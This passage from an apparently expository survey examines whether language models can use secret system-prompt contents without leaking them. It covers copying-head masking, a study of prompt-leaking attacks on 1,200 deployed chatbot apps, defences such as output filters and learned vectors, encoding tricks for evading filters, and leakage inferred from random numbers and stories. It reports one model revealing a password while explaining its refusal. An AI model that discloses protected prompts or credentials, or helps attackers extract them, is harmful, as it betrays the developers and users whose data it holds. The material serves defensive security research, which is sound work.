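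These failures raise doubts about how long the effect of Hapax would last. The paper doesn't report whether the model would still fail to copy after a little retraining. If a customer fine-tuned it on ordinary text, the training would reward copying again. The model would probably already have half of the copying mechanism, the previous-token heads, because they are also useful for other tasks, such as assembling words from their pieces.

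Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, penalised copying heads in a model that had completed most of its training. Their test uses invented words. A prompt gives the ending "il" for small, "or" for big, "um" for one and "nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model must write the word for many big wugs. The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending of the nearest example writes "wug-or-um".

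Yang and colleagues picked the ten heads that most favoured the copied answer in a 360-million-parameter model. They then trained the model on about a billion more tokens of ordinary text, penalising those heads for attending to the ending of the nearest example. The heads' attention to that ending fell almost to zero, but the ending still influenced the model's choice between the copied word and the right one more than the question did, and the model never wrote the right word. Penalising ten random heads had no effect beyond that of the extra training.

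Training on examples of the desired behavior worked much better than penalizing copying. In a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues replaced 3 percent of the additional training text with documents that define endings and then use them. Within 50 million tokens, the probability of the copied answer, relative to the right one, fell from 0.82 to almost zero. By the end of training, the model wrote the right word nearly every time, and its loss on general text had barely changed. This method takes little training, but the model could presumably still recite its prompt if asked.

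### Masking heads in finished models

A company that already has a model could try switching off the copying heads instead of training a new one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy an answer from a long document. They hid a sentence $k$, the "needle", in unrelated text and asked about it. A head counts as copying a token if it pays most attention to that token in the needle just as the model writes the same token. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies in this way, its score is

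$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

Wu and colleagues classified heads scoring above 0.1 as retrieval heads, and only about 3 to 6 percent of heads qualified. A question can activate a retrieval head, whereas an induction head needs a repeated token.

Masking the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5 percent of all heads, brought each tested model's score below 50 out of 100 on a test of retrieving a sentence (the "needle") from a long text. Masking random heads lowered scores far less. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With some retrieval heads masked, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With all of them masked, the answer was the Golden Gate Bridge.

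The same heads also help with ordinary tasks. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, masking them lowered a score for answering questions about recent news articles by 9.2 percent in one setting and 23.1 percent in another. Step-by-step reasoning also got worse because the model lost track of details in the question. Answers that the model gave from its own knowledge, without written reasoning, hardly changed. Masking therefore mostly spared the knowledge stored in the weights, but it impaired the model's ability to read the context along with its ability to copy from it.

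Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, found the same dependence while trying to improve a model rather than restrict it. They generated bad answers by masking the model's retrieval heads, then trained the intact model to prefer its normal answers. In tests with 128,000 tokens of context, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 3.09 to 5.25 at writing answers with citations and from 13.73 to 18.16 at ranking passages by relevance. When they generated the bad answers by masking other heads, the citation score rose only to 3.45 and the ranking score fell. A company that removed retrieval heads to protect its prompt would probably make its model worse at these tasks.

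Reasoning models also copy from their prompts. According to *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026), between 20.0 and 43.7 percent of the three-token sequences in seven models' written reasoning came straight from a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. The paper treats much of this copying as a bad habit and uses reinforcement learning to reduce it, so the figures don't show how much copying the reasoning requires.

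A company would also have trouble identifying which heads to remove. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that masking 87 retrieval heads in the model OLMo-2 lowered accuracy on the needle test from 100 percent to zero. In Qwen2.5, masking all 58 retrieval heads the researchers had found lowered accuracy only to 58 percent.

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers the explanation that the heads doing the copying change from one token to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were copying at any one time, but 238 of the 1,024 heads took part at some point. Lin and colleagues ran the model once to see which heads were copying, masked those heads, and ran it again to get the token. This did more damage than masking the same number of heads from a fixed list. Other heads took over some of the copying, but accuracy still fell to zero when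 the researchers masked up to 20 active heads per token. This method is impractical as a safeguard, and a permanent edit covering every head involved would remove nearly a quarter of the model's attention heads.

Finished models may also depend on these heads more than necessary. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that removing just 1 percent of induction heads substantially reduced what models could learn from examples in the prompt. This seems to contradict the Hapax results, but a model trained in the ordinary way has built its other abilities around induction heads, while a Hapax model had to develop them differently. As some evidence for this, Şahin and colleagues found that removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero, while the Hapax model lost accuracy more gradually.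 Claim B therefore looks stronger for a company that edits an existing model than for one that trains a new model.

### Paraphrase

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found the clearest separation between copying tokens and copying meaning in already trained models. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and carry over its meaning. To identify each kind, they took a head's activity on a prompt with a repeated sequence, inserted it into a prompt without the repetition, and measured how much this raised the probability of the sequence's next piece. They then replaced the strongest heads' outputs with averages from unrelated text.

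Without its token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate lists of words and give synonyms. Removing its concept heads instead made it worse at translation and synonyms, though it could still copy nonsense. Two other models behaved similarly, while the results for a fourth, Pythia, were less clear. Exact copying is therefore partly separate from at least one other useful way of using the context, even in models that nobody trained to separate them.

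After Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads, the same model paraphrased a literary sentence it was asked to repeat. It changed "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". When asked to copy a short Python loop, Llama-3-8B wrote different code that did the same thing. Removing many more heads stopped the copying altogether.

This would not protect the dental supplier's discount limit. Hapax has the same weakness because of its masking rule. If a document contains the instruction "Never offer a discount above 15 percent" and later says "we can go up to 15 percent", the pair "to 15" is new, so the loss at "15" counts and training rewards the model for copying the number from the earlier sentence. Hapax discourages the model from repeating two tokens in their old order, but not from moving a single fact into a new sentence. Concept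 heads also developed about as strongly in the Hapax model as in the ordinary one.

### One rule for all text

None of these methods can block copying from one document while allowing it from the rest of the context. Hapax's rule compares tokens without regard to who wrote them, and masking a head affects public and secret text alike. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a penalty outside the model that makes a token less likely if it would extend a sequence that has already occurred in the context. It was designed to stop models from getting stuck in loops, and it too applies to everything in the context. Blocking attention to only the system prompt would be selective, but the model could then no longer follow the prompt.

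A developer could try to make Hapax selective by putting markers around some passages in the training text and masking repetition of only those passages. The model might then learn to quote freely from everything else. Even if this worked, it would apply only to exact wording, and the model would still reproduce a secret that fits in one token.

A Hapax model would suit the dental supplier poorly. It would have trouble reading an order number back to a customer, because that requires repeating a string of tokens in the same order, but it could still reveal that discounts stop at 15 percent.

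## Hidden prompts and retrieved documents in deployed applications

The experiments on copying heads suggest that a company can't yet get a model that reads its prompt well but can't repeat it. Companies that deploy chatbots therefore leave the copying ability alone and try to control when the model uses it. Most put confidential material in the system prompt and add an instruction not to reveal it. Anyone who can chat with the model can test whether this works, so deployed applications are an easy place to find evidence on Claim C, that a model that can use a text in its context can also reveal it.

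### Twelve hundred applications

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They picked applications to cover a range of popularity, functions and categories, rather than at random. A program sent each application requests that security enthusiasts had already published, ten times each, and logged the replies.

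Altogether, 1,064 applications leaked. The number ranged from 162 of 200 applications (81 percent) on the best platform to 187 of 200 (93.5 percent) on the worst. The researchers don't say which platform is which.

The developers had not published their prompts, so the researchers needed a way to tell a real prompt from an invented one. They asked the developers they could reach. For the rest, they counted a leak if the same request produced text with a consistent meaning in at least seven of ten tries, and two researchers who read the logs separately both judged it to be the prompt. They don't report how many leaks they confirmed each way. They contacted 368 developers, so they probably confirmed about two thirds or more of the leaks by consistency and their own judgement.

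Consistent replies can still be wrong, though, because a model asked for a travel planner's prompt might make up much the same plausible instructions every time. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) had a better check in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* because they already knew the prompts. They compared replies to many different requests and trained a classifier to estimate from their agreement whether a reply was genuine. Its confident guesses were right more than 90 percent of the time for nearly every model. Agreement between repeats of a single request is weaker evidence. *Just Ask* (2026), which reports extracting system prompts from all 41 models tested, also relies on consistency between attempts.

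Some leaks can be confirmed without such a check. One travel application printed a key for Amap, a Chinese mapping service. A model is very unlikely to invent a valid key, and the developer cancelled this one after hearing from the researchers. The test could also have missed leaks, because it used only published requests and didn't adapt them to each application. I suspect the true rate is high whether the test counted too many leaks or too few, but the difference between 81 and 93 percent may not mean much.

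About 52 percent of the leaking applications had a secrecy instruction in the prompt, such as "Under no circumstances will you ever give anyone the instructions". This alone doesn't show that such instructions are useless, because nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak also had one. But even if all 136 did, about 80 percent of the applications with a secrecy instruction would still have leaked.

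Every leaked prompt gave away the application's task and rules, which is enough for a competitor to copy it. Other contents were rarer:

| What the leaked prompt contained | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Names and settings of tools and workflows | 5.1% |
| Private documents from a knowledge base | 4.7% |
| The developer's name, address or other personal details | 2.9% |
| Access keys and similar credentials | 1.6% |
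| The platform's own rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% |

About 17 applications leaked credentials, which developers can prevent by keeping keys out of prompts. All six platforms acknowledged the findings, and Alibaba and Baidu classed them as medium-severity vulnerabilities. Under its published policy, OpenAI does not offer bug-report rewards for such problems because they are not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

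Extraction rates may be lower for agents, which act through tools and often show the user only a finished result. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026, *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*) found that an older attack recovered less as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and even less when software removed everything but the final answer. They also built a stronger attack that reversed part of this decline.

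Their paper also shows that word overlap can be a misleading measure of whether a prompt has been recovered. In one example, the true prompt was an instruction for an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A "recovered" version with an instruction to refuse that task scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a version that kept the task but changed the wording scored 27.

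### Defences compared

Yang and colleagues also built a benchmark from 50 realistic system prompts, with 200 attacks for each of three models and about 5,000 ordinary questions. The models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each defence from 1 to 10 on how much of the prompt came out, how useful the answers to ordinary questions were, and how closely those answers matched the undefended model's. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

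| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness | Match with undefended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| Instruction to refer only to short passages | 7.09 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| Decoy prompt | 6.20 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| Output detection (PromptKeeper) | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| Learned input vectors (PromptObfuscation) | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| Learned vectors in inner layers (SysVec) | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
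| AREA, the researchers' own method | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

The second defence aims to limit the model's attention to distant parts of the prompt, but only with an instruction such as "Your referenced sentence cannot be longer than 20 words." The network can still attend to the whole prompt. This defence allowed the most leakage on all three models.

PromptKeeper measures the probability the model assigns to its own reply and compares it with the probabilities of typical harmless replies. If the reply's probability is unusual, the software generates another reply. On the other two models, PromptKeeper cut leakage to about 2.5, but usefulness fell to between 4 and 4.5. Users of real applications ask open-ended questions, and the probabilities of harmless replies vary so much that the detector raises many false alarms.

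PromptObfuscation and SysVec remove the readable prompt. Normally the software turns each token of the prompt into a vector before the network processes it. PromptObfuscation searches for other vectors that don't correspond to particular words but make the model answer sample questions as it would with the real prompt. SysVec does something similar but adds its vectors partway through the network. The attacks then recover almost nothing, because the model's input no longer contains the prompt's text.

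Of these defences, this one comes closest to refuting Claim C. Suppose the dental supplier trains such vectors on sample price negotiations. The vectors must encode the 15 percent limit in some form, or the model couldn't apply it. But the dispute with Harlow that led to the rule never changes an answer, so nothing in training would favour encoding it. In that respect the vectors would resemble the ten-line program that contains only the limit.

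The low usefulness scores undermine the comparison, because the real prompt did its job better. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the sample questions, which can't cover everything a complex prompt makes a model do. They also prove that replacing a whole prompt requires vectors with enough capacity to represent every distinct behaviour. That requirement is probably easy to meet here, because a 500-token prompt from a vocabulary of 128,000 contains at most about 8,500 bits, and a single vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold more than 65,000.

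The leakage score is also unreliable when the secret is short. It measures how much of the whole prompt a reply reveals, so a reply that reveals only the discount limit could still score close to 1.

### Attention drift

To explain why secrecy instructions fail, Yang and colleagues looked at where the three models direct their attention. They combined 10 system prompts, 100 secrecy instructions and 200 attacks, and computed for each reply

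$$\text{defence attention ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}.$$

$A_{\text{def}}$ is the average attention from the reply to each token of the secrecy instruction, and $A_{\text{adv}}$ is the average to each token of the attack. The ratio of $A_{\text{def}}$ to $A_{\text{adv}}$ tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, starting with the first token of the reply. The paper calls this attention drift.

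In their account, the model is trying to respond to the user's latest message, so the tokens of that message match what it is looking for slightly better. The network then exponentiates the matching scores to turn them into proportions, which magnifies small differences. If $\rho$ is the share of tokens with a score of at least zero and $\mu$ is the average of those scores, an attack token gets roughly

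$$\frac{\rho_{\text{adv}}}{\rho_{\text{def}}}\; e^{\,\mu_{\text{adv}}-\mu_{\text{def}}}$$

times as much attention as a token of the instruction. Putting in the averages they measured for successful attacks gives about 1.2 for the two Llama models and 1.6 for Mistral. That is a fairly modest advantage. In their illustration of a successful attack, the instruction gets almost no attention, so a few tokens with unusually high scores would have to account for most of the effect.

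The link between attention and leaking is also only a correlation. A model may attend to the secrecy instruction because it is already refusing and takes the wording of its refusal from that instruction. This explanation is especially plausible for attention in the last layer, which the researchers used by default.

AREA provides a partial test, because it changes attention deliberately. It keeps the readable prompt and the secrecy instruction, and inserts eight learned vectors after them. Training chooses the vectors $s$ to minimise

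$$\lambda_t L_{\text{attention}}(s) + \lambda_b L_{\text{refusal}}(s) + \lambda_u L_{\text{usability}}(s).$$

The first term rewards the model for attending to the secrecy instruction as it begins a reply. The second rewards a fixed refusal when the user attempts an extraction, and the third keeps answers to ordinary questions close to the originals. Leakage rose when the researchers removed the attention term, and slightly more when they removed the refusal term. The attention term therefore seems to help, but much of AREA's success may come from ordinary refusal training. Attention drift remains a plausible partial explanation of leakage.

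AREA also protected the prompt less well when an attacking model revised its requests over 90 rounds. In the harshest version of this test, the attempts that came closest to the true prompt were kept, and the similarity in meaning between the replies and the prompt rose to about 0.67, roughly the same as with a secrecy instruction alone in the main test. A real attacker couldn't select attempts this way without already knowing the prompt. Most of the leaked text was paraphrase, and giving the usability term less weight restored some of the protection.

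### Filters on the output

A filter doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Zhang and colleagues tried one that returns an empty reply whenever the output shares five consecutive words with the secret prompt. With the dental supplier's rule, "Never offer a discount above 15 percent", it would treat three possible replies as follows:

| Reply | Filter | Does the customer learn the limit? |
|---|---|---|
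| "My rule is: never offer a discount above 15 percent." | Blocks it | No |
| "Sorry, I can never offer a discount above that." | Blocks it | No, and the reply was harmless |
| "The most I can take off is 15 percent." | Passes it | Yes |

The filter stopped every extraction from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, when the attacker asked for the plain text. Zhang and colleagues then asked three models to disguise the text in a way the attacker could reverse. They counted an attack as successful if it recovered at least 90 percent of the prompt's tokens in order. On average across three sets of prompts, the attack almost never worked on a 7-billion-parameter model, which wasn't good enough at following the instructions for disguising its output. It worked 35 percent of the time on a model with 33 billion parameters and 72 percent of the time on one with 70 billion.

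Current models can disguise text far more reliably than those of 2023, which supports the 2023 conclusion that filters would get weaker as models became more capable. But developers have also trained models to recognise and refuse requests for disguised text. In a test by OpenAI (2025), Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all scored 1.000, the maximum, at protecting a password against a fixed set of attacks. In a harder variant, Opus 4's reasoning correctly identified a request as a trick and concluded that it should reveal nothing, but its reply printed the password while explaining why the user's message didn't match it.

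Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to put a developer's instructions above a user's. An attacking model wrote new attacks throughout training, and simple programs checked whether each reply broke the rules. Some exercises gave the model a password and told it the password was not confidential, so refusing every question about passwords would fail. Against human testers who adapted their approach, the share of replies that followed the rules rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. The model lost a little quality in ordinary conversation. The tests covered many kinds of rules besides secrecy, but a failure rate of nearly 12 percent would be far too high for protecting a valuable secret.

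Failure rates per attempt have since fallen much further for some attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of automated attempts by a user to override its instructions. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,400 tries, which a program can send cheaply. Attempts on one application aren't independent, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

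*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an attacking model that tried to extract three invented credentials from a prompt, learning from its failures ten attempts at a time. Most defences looked strong after 250 attempts, but every one that relied on the model's obedience or on screening the user's messages leaked credentials within 3,000. In a separate comparison without added defences, GPT-5.4 revealed all three credentials within 100 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 3,000 to reach its worst result. These failures are less surprising because no rule had been added telling the models to keep the credentials secret.

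Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells security testing, recorded no leaks in 15,000 attempts against an output filter. However, the filter and the scoring both looked for exact pieces of the prompt, so the filter blocked the same replies that would have counted as leaks. They acknowledge that this misses paraphrased and encoded text. The experiment shows that the filter reliably catches exact copies, which is useful for protecting a long random key, but the attacker may still have learned about the prompt from other replies.

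A company can also monitor users' messages instead of the model's replies. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, describe AdvGuard, which links similar messages within a conversation and looks for repeated rephrasings of one request. Against two attacks that learn from the model's replies, it reduced exact leaks to 1 percent or less and partial leaks to at most 9 percent. It wrongly flagged up to 3.4 percent of harmless messages, and it can't link messages an attacker sends from different accounts. Nayan and colleagues caution that a drop in measured leakage doesn't amount to confidentiality.

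### Protected articles supplied by retrieval

Many applications use retrieval, in which software searches a collection for documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's context. The model can then reproduce a news article word for word even if the article was not in its training data. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoTaEval, a benchmark that covers both retrieved and memorised text. It tests whether a model can stop reproducing a news article or a book chapter while still answering questions about it or summarising it.

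For the retrieval test, they put a protected passage in the context, gave the model its opening and let it continue. They compared the output with the original on eight measures, from exact matches to similarity in meaning. The "win rate" is how often a method gave less similar output than another method picked at random, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much text still came out. For news articles and Llama-2-70B, the results were:

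| Method | Win rate against copying | Score on questions about the protected articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 59.5 |
| Instruction not to violate copyright | 28.4% | 59.4 |
| MemFree filter | 62.8% | 51.4 |
| Random noise added to token scores | 68.9% | 12.0 |

The noise stopped copying mainly by ruining the model's answers. MemFree, which blocks exact copies token by token, gave a much better balance between preventing copying and preserving answer quality. But the model often misspelled a word or added a space and then continued with the article, though no one had asked it to evade the filter. This happened because the original continuation was still the most probable one after the small change. On the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the plain instruction had a higher win rate than MemFree, at 59.1 percent against 45.7 percent.

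Wei and colleagues also tested a method for memorised articles that uses the model's ability to copy against itself. The software finds the protected article $c$ that best matches the user's request $x$ and runs the model on both. It then chooses the next token from

$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid x) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid c)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score for token $y$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Tokens that the article itself makes likely lose points. This reduced copying, but generation took about twice as long. When the software found the right article for every question, the score for facts fell from 40.5 to 5.7, because the subtraction penalised the facts along with the wording.

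### Theoretical limits on filters

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) sets out the guarantee that a filter can give. Let $J$ be a judge that returns 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, and let $s_0$ be a reply known to be safe, such as "I can't help with that." The filtered model is

$$M_{\text{filter}}(p) = \begin{cases} s_0 & \text{if } J(M(p)) = 1,\\ M(p) & \text{if } J(M(p)) = 0.\end{cases}$$

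No prompt $p$ can make this system produce something that $J$ classifies as a leak. This guarantee covers only the leaks that $J$ detects, which for the five-word filter are five-word matches.

A better judge would look at meaning. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no such judge can be reliable if the model can rewrite its output in any reversible code and the user may know a code that the judge doesn't. They also assume that a forbidden message remains forbidden in code if its reader can decode it. The proof is short:

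1. Suppose the judge permits some replies, such as "Our gloves come in blue", and forbids others, such as "The limit is 15 percent."
2. There is a reversible code that turns the forbidden reply into the permitted one.
3. The user may know this code, so the permitted reply may be the forbidden one in disguise, and the judge has to forbid it too.
4. The same argument applies to every permitted reply. A consistent judge must therefore forbid everything or permit everything.

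This is correct, but the attack is difficult to carry out. A model can't follow an arbitrary code perfectly, though giving it a tool for running programs helps. The user also has to explain the code to the model, usually in a message that the company can read. Glukhov and colleagues reply that the explanation could be a computer program, and that Rice's theorem shows no general procedure can determine what every program does. As they concede, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but checking programs is hard in practice too. Their result also concerns perfect filters, so a filter that fails once in a million attempts would count as a failure in the proof, though it might be good enough for the dental supplier.

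Glukhov and colleagues accept one solution, which is to let the model choose only from a list of approved replies. If the supplier allowed only "Yes, I can give you that discount" and "No, that's too much", the text of the prompt could never appear on a customer's screen. But they also point out that a user can assemble something forbidden from permitted replies. If the model agreed to answer questions about its prompt with "yes" and "no", a user could work out the whole text from about five replies per letter.

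## Secrets inferred from text that never states them

Output filters and lists of approved replies control the wording that reaches a customer. The dental supplier's prompt also contains its confidential 22 percent margin. Suppose a customer asks the chatbot for 20 random two-digit numbers. One list could easily omit 22 by chance, but if 22 is still missing after fifty such lists, the customer can guess that the model was instructed to keep that number secret, even though no reply mentioned it and a filter had no reason to block any of them.

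Three studies from 2026 measured this kind of leakage using requests unrelated to the secret. They tested Claim C, that if a model can use a text in its context, it can also reveal it.

### When a reply reveals nothing

Let $q$ be a request, $y$ the model's reply and $s$ the secret in its context. An observer who is weighing two possible secrets, $s$ and $s'$, updates the odds by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(s \mid q, y)}{P(s' \mid q, y)} = \frac{P(s)}{P(s')} \times \frac{P(y \mid q, s)}{P(y \mid q, s')}.$$

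The reply leaves the odds unchanged only if the last fraction equals one. So the model leaks nothing on request $q$ only if

$$P(y \mid q, s) = P(y \mid q, s') \quad \text{for every reply } y \text{ and every pair of secrets } s, s'.$$

A model that meets this condition gives the same replies, equally often, whatever the margin is. The company could change 22 to 35 in the prompt and the replies to that request would not change, so the secret is of no use in answering it. Whenever the secret does affect the replies to a request, those replies leak something about it.

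This doesn't prove Claim C, because the condition applies to one request at a time. A short program could ask for the sales manager's password and read and use the margin only if the password is right, so a customer without the password would learn nothing about the margin. A language model could in principle behave the same way, but it has no separate step that controls whether it reads the margin, because attention covers the whole context at every token. Training therefore has to reduce the margin's influence on unrelated replies, and only experiments can show whether it does.

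Training almost certainly can't shrink that influence to exactly zero. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extended the proof to next-token probabilities in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. The difference between the two outputs is a very smooth function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so small that random initialization almost surely misses it. A single example of weights that give the two prompts different outputs rules out the first case. The proof also shows that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into that small set.

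The proof assumes weights that are exact real numbers, which computers only approximate. More importantly, it sets no lower limit on the difference. If the probability of some reply changed by one in a million, an observer would need on the order of a trillion replies to notice, and the supplier could accept a leak that small. The theorem rules out perfect secrecy for a model that samples from its full distribution, but it doesn't establish whether a real customer could learn the margin.

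### Codes recovered from lists of numbers

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret code of one, two, four or eight digits and told them never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. They then asked for harmless things, such as 20 random numbers of the same length as the code or a recipe with exact measurements. For each commercial model, they fine-tuned a small language model, the decoder, to guess the code from the replies. They trained the decoder on replies produced with codes they had chosen, and tested it on held-out replies.

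It recovered every two-digit code in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit codes, where a blind guess is right once in 10,000, it recovered 82 percent from Opus and 44 percent from Gemini. For eight-digit codes, it got 41 percent of the individual digits right for Gemini, compared with 10 percent by chance.

GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast reportedly never exceeded chance with codes of four or more digits. But the same paper reports that every model of the eight except GPT-5.4 nano revealed the first digit of an eight-digit code more than 30 percent of the time, so Grok 4.1 Fast must have leaked something even at that length.

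All these figures are best cases, picked afterwards from many combinations of request and decoder. Most tests used only about 100 codes, so picking the best of several dozen combinations could raise a chance score of 10 percent to nearly 20, but it couldn't produce 82 percent where chance is 0.01 percent. Decoders trained on shuffled codes gained almost nothing, which rules out a flaw in the training procedure. The models also refused all 160 direct requests for the code, but each model received only 20, and it took thousands to break some of the defences against direct disclosure.

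The 82 percent came from a method that based each request on the digits already guessed. The first request was for 100 random four-digit numbers, which the decoder used to guess the first digit of the code. The next was for numbers starting with that digit, which it used to guess the second, and so on. With fixed requests, the decoder recovered 44 percent of Opus's codes. Adapting the requests made the results for Gemini worse.

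A dental supplier could refuse to produce random numbers, which few of its customers need, but replies to other requests can also reveal a secret. Fairoze and colleagues sent six of the models 178 real requests from a public collection of chats, with a single-digit secret in the context. They deleted every digit from the replies and trained simpler decoders on what remained. A decoder using the meaning of Opus's replies picked the right digit in 61 percent of 80 tests. For GPT-5.4, a decoder using features such as the length of the reply was right 41 percent of the time. Even for GPT-5.4 nano, accuracy reached 26 percent, where chance is 10 percent. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets did no better than chance.

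Surprisingly, a digit in the prompt affects the length or meaning of an answer about something else. But because a digit has only ten possible values, the decoder had seen each one many times in training, so these results don't show that longer secrets would leak this way.

Fairoze and colleagues also tried to detect personal details in an assistant's memory. They gave Opus a random selection from 15 facts about one user, had it write routine texts such as an email to an employer, and trained a decoder to judge whether each fact had been in the context. The decoder answered yes for 64 percent of the facts that were there and 32 percent of those that weren't. They also compared it with a language model that only looked for mentions of each fact. At the same false alarm rate, the decoder found 14 percent of the facts and the language model found 8 percent. The difference is real, but it comes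 from a single user profile, and an employer using the decoder could rarely be confident about any one fact.

### A secret word in a story

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether a secret affects the subject of a piece of writing. They gave models a word such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret word, so guessing would be right half the time.

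The secret word never appeared in any story. But when the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a slender stringed instrument and a bow, and when it was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A filter that searched for the secret word would have passed both stories. When the reader had no list of options and up to 20 guesses per trial, it named Opus's word in 14 of 30 trials.

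The table shows how often the reader picked the right text. For the second column, Holtzman and West gave a stronger instruction to avoid all themes and imagery associated with the word.

| Model | Story, told not to reveal the word | Story, told to avoid all associations | Short joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 54.8% |
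| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 50.0% |

Each percentage for stories summarises 420 judgements, but these come from pairs of only 15 stories, one per secret word. A few unusual stories could therefore shift a score considerably. The paper's significance tests treat the judgements as independent, so they overstate the strength of the evidence. The effect still seems solid, because it also appeared with two other sets of words, though common nouns drawn at random leaked less. GPT-5.4's 41.9 percent is harder to interpret. Two other models that read its stories scored 43 and 50 percent, so those stories may have leaked very little.

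A secrecy instruction helped some models hide the secret in their stories. Without it, the reader picked the right story at least 97 percent of the time for every model in the table except Opus. For Opus, the reader was right 78 percent of the time with or without the instruction.

Short jokes leaked nothing that the reader could detect. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so the choice of word can have had little influence. For the other four words, it told a joke about a library, which it also told every time it had no secret. Somebody who knew this pattern could therefore take the atom joke as a sign that the prompt contained a secret word. The reader didn't know the pattern, so its failure shows only that the jokes don't resemble the words. The prompts with and without a secret also differed in other ways, so something other than the secret may have changed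 the joke.

For Sonnet and DeepSeek, longer jokes with several paragraphs of set-up leaked the secret word about as much as stories did. Five-paragraph essays clearly leaked it only for Llama, which tended to choose a topic close to the word. A story requires many choices that the request leaves open, such as the setting and the main character's job, and the secret can influence each one.

### Avoidance

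The stronger instruction pushed most scores far below 50 percent. To hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. The reader, asked which story hid the word, looked for something patient and so tended to pick the other story. Someone who knew about the instruction could reverse the answers. For GPT-5.4, this would turn 8.8 percent into 91.2 percent, so the instruction to hide the word made its stories much easier to tell apart.

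Avoidance occurs when a model instructed to protect a value steers away from it, leaving a gap in its output that reveals the value. Fairoze and colleagues call this "suppression", a term better kept for content that is hidden but recoverable.

For two-digit numbers, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model picks evenly among the 100 values from 00 to 99 but never writes 22. After 1,000 numbers, or fifty lists of 20, the expected count of other values that are missing by luck is

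$$99 \times 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.004.$$

The number 22 will almost certainly be the only one missing. A model could prevent this by writing 22 as often as any other number, but a model that interprets "never reveal this value" too cautiously would treat that as forbidden.

To find a four-digit code by looking only for the one missing value, an attacker would need more than 100,000 numbers. Fairoze and colleagues' adaptive method used far fewer, so Opus must have distorted more than the frequency of the code itself. If the code were 7351 and Opus avoided only that number, it would leave out one in a thousand of the numbers that start with 7, which no one could notice in a list of 100, so its choice of first digits must have shifted too.

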